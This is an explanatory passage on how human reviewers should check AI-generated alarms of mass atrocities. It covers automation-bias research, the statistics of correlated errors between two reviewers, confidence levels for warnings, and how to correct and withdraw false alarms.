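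Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

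Wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

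*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes the situation closest to a false massacre alarm. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the markings. The very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

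Time pressure can make such errors larger without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but it also led them to replace correct judgements with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not raise this rate, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

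*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. This is somewhat reassuring about professional imagery analysts, but not about volunteers.

Whether reviewers should see the machine's output depends on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. If those effects carried over to conflict alarms, the feedback would help only if it were right more than about 26% of the time. The hypothetical heat detector described earlier, whose alarms are correct 1.3% of the time, would then make its reviewers less accurate.

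It may be better for the reviewer and the AI system to judge each case separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI system judge independently and a human approves the final choice. The second method was more accurate, even when the advice came with explanations, except where people's own accuracy was no better than chance. That exception matters for satellite images in which a body is only a few pixels long, because reviewers may be little better than chance at recognising one.

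Some precautions are easy to take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting an alarm should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it. Experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that even a short reminder that AI can be wrong makes people less likely to adopt its errors. But reviewers can also be too sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

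### Other signals and innocent explanations

The second signal should be one that the most likely innocent cause of the first would not produce. For a post or video, OHCHR recommends three checks. Investigators examine the source, for example whether the account's other posts fit someone living in the country concerned. They examine the file for signs of editing. They then compare the content with facts they can establish separately, such as the weather that day or the position of a building.

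Before checking, the reviewer also lists the peaceful events that could have caused the alarm and writes down what each would look like. This prevents the problem at El Fasher, where the researchers counted both objects that stayed in place and objects that disappeared as evidence of bodies.

| First signal | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Stubble burning, wildfire | Whether buildings burned, and how many fires the same week usually brings |
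| Collapsed buildings | Earthquake, demolition | Earthquake catalogues, whether the site was cleared in an orderly way |
| Explosion | Quarry or mine | Distance to known sites, time of day, the operator's blasting schedule |
| Silent phones | Power cut, ordered shutdown | Neighbouring towns, the phone company |
| Report or video | Old footage, drill, film | The earliest copy, landmarks, the original witness |

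The list should include rival violent explanations too. At Adi Chilo, whether anyone had committed a crime against the villagers depended on whether there had been a battle or a reprisal. OHCHR recommends working with several hypotheses and having colleagues review the result, since investigators otherwise tend to select evidence that fits their first idea. It helps to assign one person to argue for the innocent explanation.

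Ruling out every explanation on the list does not prove an attack, because the real cause may not be on it. The viral "pool of blood" near El Fasher turned out to be a watering hole, which few people outside the region would have thought to list. Someone who knows the local farming calendar, building methods and holidays may therefore be more useful at this step than another imagery specialist.

### What a second reviewer adds

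If a detector raises ten alarms a day and two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 6.7 hours of working time a day, before anyone has ordered an image or telephoned a witness.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true alarms and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, and their errors are unrelated. If an alarm passes only when both reviewers accept it, 81% of true alarms and 0.25% of false ones pass. If one acceptance is enough, 99% of true alarms and 9.75% of false ones pass.

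The hypothetical heat detector raises about ten alarms a day. Each week, 70 are false and an average of 0.9 are correct. The table shows how the rules apply to this detector.

| Rule | True alarms passed | False alarms passed | False alarms left per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 5% | 3.5 | 19% |
| Both must accept, unrelated errors | 81% | 0.25% | 0.2 | 81% |
| Both must accept, correlation of 0.5 | 85.5% | 2.6% | 1.8 | 30% |
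| Either may accept, unrelated errors | 99% | 9.75% | 6.8 | 12% |

The third row shows how much depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If each errs at a rate *e* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong about the same alarm is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

If two reviewers each accept 5% of false alarms and their errors are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), both accept 0.25% of them. With *ρ* = 0.5, both accept 2.6%, about ten times as many. With *ρ* = 1, they always make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Correlation also weakens the rule that one reviewer's acceptance is enough, because the second reviewer accepts fewer of the true alarms that the first rejected.

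Keeping the reviewers apart prevents the correlated errors that arise when they talk to each other or see the same score. Both may still make the same error if the image itself is misleading, for example by mistaking a herd of cattle for bodies. Reviewers with different backgrounds are less likely to share such an error.

A team can save time by sending the second reviewer only the alarms that the first has accepted. In this example, that is about four alarms a week, and it cuts the total workload from 6.7 to about 3.5 hours a day. But the second reviewer knows that a colleague found each alarm convincing. Mixing in an equal number of rejected alarms, unmarked, would hide which ones the first reviewer accepted and add about 12 minutes of work a day. It might also catch a real attack that the first reviewer had dismissed.

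Where an opinion comes from can affect how hard people look for mistakes in it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the software flagged too many healthy women. Disagreements also take time to resolve. In another trial that the study cites, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cases needing arbitration by 38%. The two reviewers in the invented example would disagree on about one alarm a day, which a third person could settle.

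Reviewers who rarely see a real attack may also stop recognising one. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Roughly 1% of the heat detector's alarms are real attacks. If both reviewers missed 30% and their errors were unrelated, only 49% of true alarms would pass, not 81%. Adding old, verified attacks to the queue as tests would keep reviewers in practice and measure their error rates. The software must remove these tests before anything leaves the review room, or they could cause a false alarm like the American one in 1979, when exercise data got into the live warning system.

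Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, before the organisation using the system acts on it. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's accompanying explanation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that such oversight works only if the people doing it have the training and authority to question the software.

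The rule does not cover conflict detectors, and the Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities may also be exempt from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rule is a useful example of how to word such a requirement, but there is no experience yet of how well it works.

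### Confidence levels and what they permit

After the checks, the team assigns one of four levels. Higher levels permit actions that could do more harm if the alarm were false.

| Level | Evidence required | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | A score above the threshold | Save the evidence, order an image, consult other sensors |
| Possible | One reviewer finds violence plausible | Ask trusted contacts if this is safe, inform other monitors in confidence |
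| Probable | Two independent reviewers, two kinds of signal, main innocent explanations tested | Privately warn aid agencies and others who can protect people, stating what remains uncertain |
| Confirmed | Also direct evidence, such as a verified video or independent witnesses | Publish the finding, warn the public |

Each claim needs its own confidence level. A team may have confirmed that a village burned, think it probable that attackers burned it, and have no good evidence of how many people died. If the team gives the whole report one label, readers may think the accusation against an army is as certain as the fire.

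UN satellite analysts already separate some of these judgements. One dataset in UNOSAT's *ArcGIS REST Services Directory* has a field for the analyst's confidence, with values such as "Very High", "Medium" and "Uncertain". A separate field records whether anyone has checked the finding on the ground, with values including "Validated (not correct)". With both fields, analysts can later check how often "Very High" findings were wrong.

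MIMU's *Satellite-based Assessment from UNOSAT* shows how much such labels matter. In 52 towns and village tracts in Myanmar, UNOSAT identified 1,095 damaged structures and 1,325 potentially damaged ones. Counting both groups as damaged would have more than doubled the total. The assessment was labelled preliminary, and UNOSAT invited corrections from people on the ground.

The same damage label can mean different things at different organisations. Guidelines from IWG-SEM, an international working group on satellite emergency mapping, list damage scales with two to five classes. A monitoring group should therefore publish its definitions and use the same ones for every alarm.

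The levels leave room for judgement. The World Bank's *Damage to Buildings and Infrastructure* warns that nobody has verified the estimates in its maps of Gaza by field survey or satellite imagery, and says that the team is acquiring sharp images to check them. Publishing unverified estimates is easier to defend in this case because the war is already well known and the maps do not show a new attack. An equally uncertain claim that soldiers have massacred a village in peacetime could start reprisals before anyone has checked it.

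### Delay, danger and the right to release a warning

People may be dying while the reviewers deliberate, but skipping the reviewers would save little time and remove the main protection against error. Two people working at the same time need 20 minutes, whereas delivery of a new image took 18 to 20 hours in the Sudan fire study.

When an attack may be continuing, it makes more sense to set a deadline for the second signal. If no image has arrived after, say, three hours, the team acts on what it has. It could then send an aid agency a private warning at the "possible" level, as long as it includes the probability and identifies the missing check. People nearby could also receive advice that is safe to follow even if the alarm is false, such as avoiding a particular road. Advice to abandon a village needs much stronger evidence, because the journey may be more dangerous than staying.

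Checking an alarm can put people at risk. A phone call from abroad to a villager may attract the attention of whoever controls the network. OHCHR advises investigators to withhold material that could endanger witnesses, victims or their communities, and warns that pieces of data that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Nathaniel Raymond told XCEPT that ethics boards concentrate on data about individuals and overlook data about groups, such as which ethnic community lives where. An exact map of where survivors are hiding could lead attackers to them even if it contains no names. A public report can give only the district, while a trusted rescuer receives the coordinates.

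Deciding who should be allowed to release a warning is harder. In an air raid or invasion, there is a strong case for leaving it to the authorities, because conflicting warnings from several groups could send people in opposite directions. If the government's own forces are the attackers, or an armed group controls the town, independent monitors have to work through aid organisations, local radio or community networks that people already trust.

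Before a crisis begins, the team should decide who has the right to release a warning. For each level, it names a person who can approve the permitted actions and a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should not be one of the two reviewers, who may have become attached to their conclusion. The team should also log any decision not to warn, with reasons, because a monitoring group may have political or financial motives for staying silent.

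### Warnings that go out unreviewed

Some air-raid warnings reach the public without anyone checking them first. In Israel, radar tracks an incoming rocket, a computer estimates where it will land, and sirens sound automatically in the areas at risk. People next to Gaza have about 15 seconds to reach shelter and people in Tel Aviv have about 90, which is too little time for a reviewer to do anything useful.

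Automation is justified there because the sensor detects the weapon itself, the warning covers a limited area, and a false alarm usually means people spend a few minutes in a shelter. The siren also doesn't identify who fired. Most alarms based on fires, silent phones or news reports meet none of these conditions. They usually arrive after the attack has begun, the safest response is unclear, and a warning may amount to an accusation.

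Sentry, which the company Hala Systems ran in Syria from 2016, came closer to the kind of monitoring discussed here. Observers reported military aircraft taking off and flying past. Software compared each flight with earlier ones, estimated where and when the aircraft might strike, and sent warnings through sirens and messaging apps. Sentry was independent of the government, whose aircraft were among those it warned about. But it relied on human observers and advised people only to take cover briefly, so it supports the case for automatic air-raid warnings and not for automatic announcements of massacres.

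A reasonable rule is to allow an unreviewed public warning only if the danger will probably arrive before a person could check it, the recommended action does little harm, and the system has a measured record of false alarms. The system also needs a quick way to tell everyone that the danger has passed.

### Recording, correcting and withdrawing

False alarms can make people ignore true ones, although the strength of this effect varies between experiments. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly lowering the aid's false-alarm rate did not significantly change whether people followed its advice. Adding the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions, which is a good reason to attach a probability to a conflict warning.

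Evidence from real disasters suggests a larger effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. The study was observational, so other differences between the areas may explain part of the gap.

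In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. When 25% of alarms are true, people who respond this way ignore three-quarters of the true ones. Reviewers may do the same if a monitoring group sends them every weak signal.

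Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original alarm, through the same channel and with equal prominence. A team should write the withdrawal message in advance, which Hawaii's emergency agency had not done in 2018. OHCHR advises investigators to correct their errors or report them to people who can limit the harm. The team should state what was wrong, because "no massacre took place" and "we can no longer support our claim" mean different things. If the evidence supports only the second, people in the area may still be in danger.

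The team keeps the withdrawn alarm in its log, along with the reviewers' first estimates and the eventual outcome. It should leave unresolved alarms marked as such. After a year or two, the team can check whether about 70% of the alarms that reviewers rated at 70% turned out to be true. It can also replace the assumed error rates of 10% and 5% with its own, and see whether its two reviewers tend to be wrong about the same cases.
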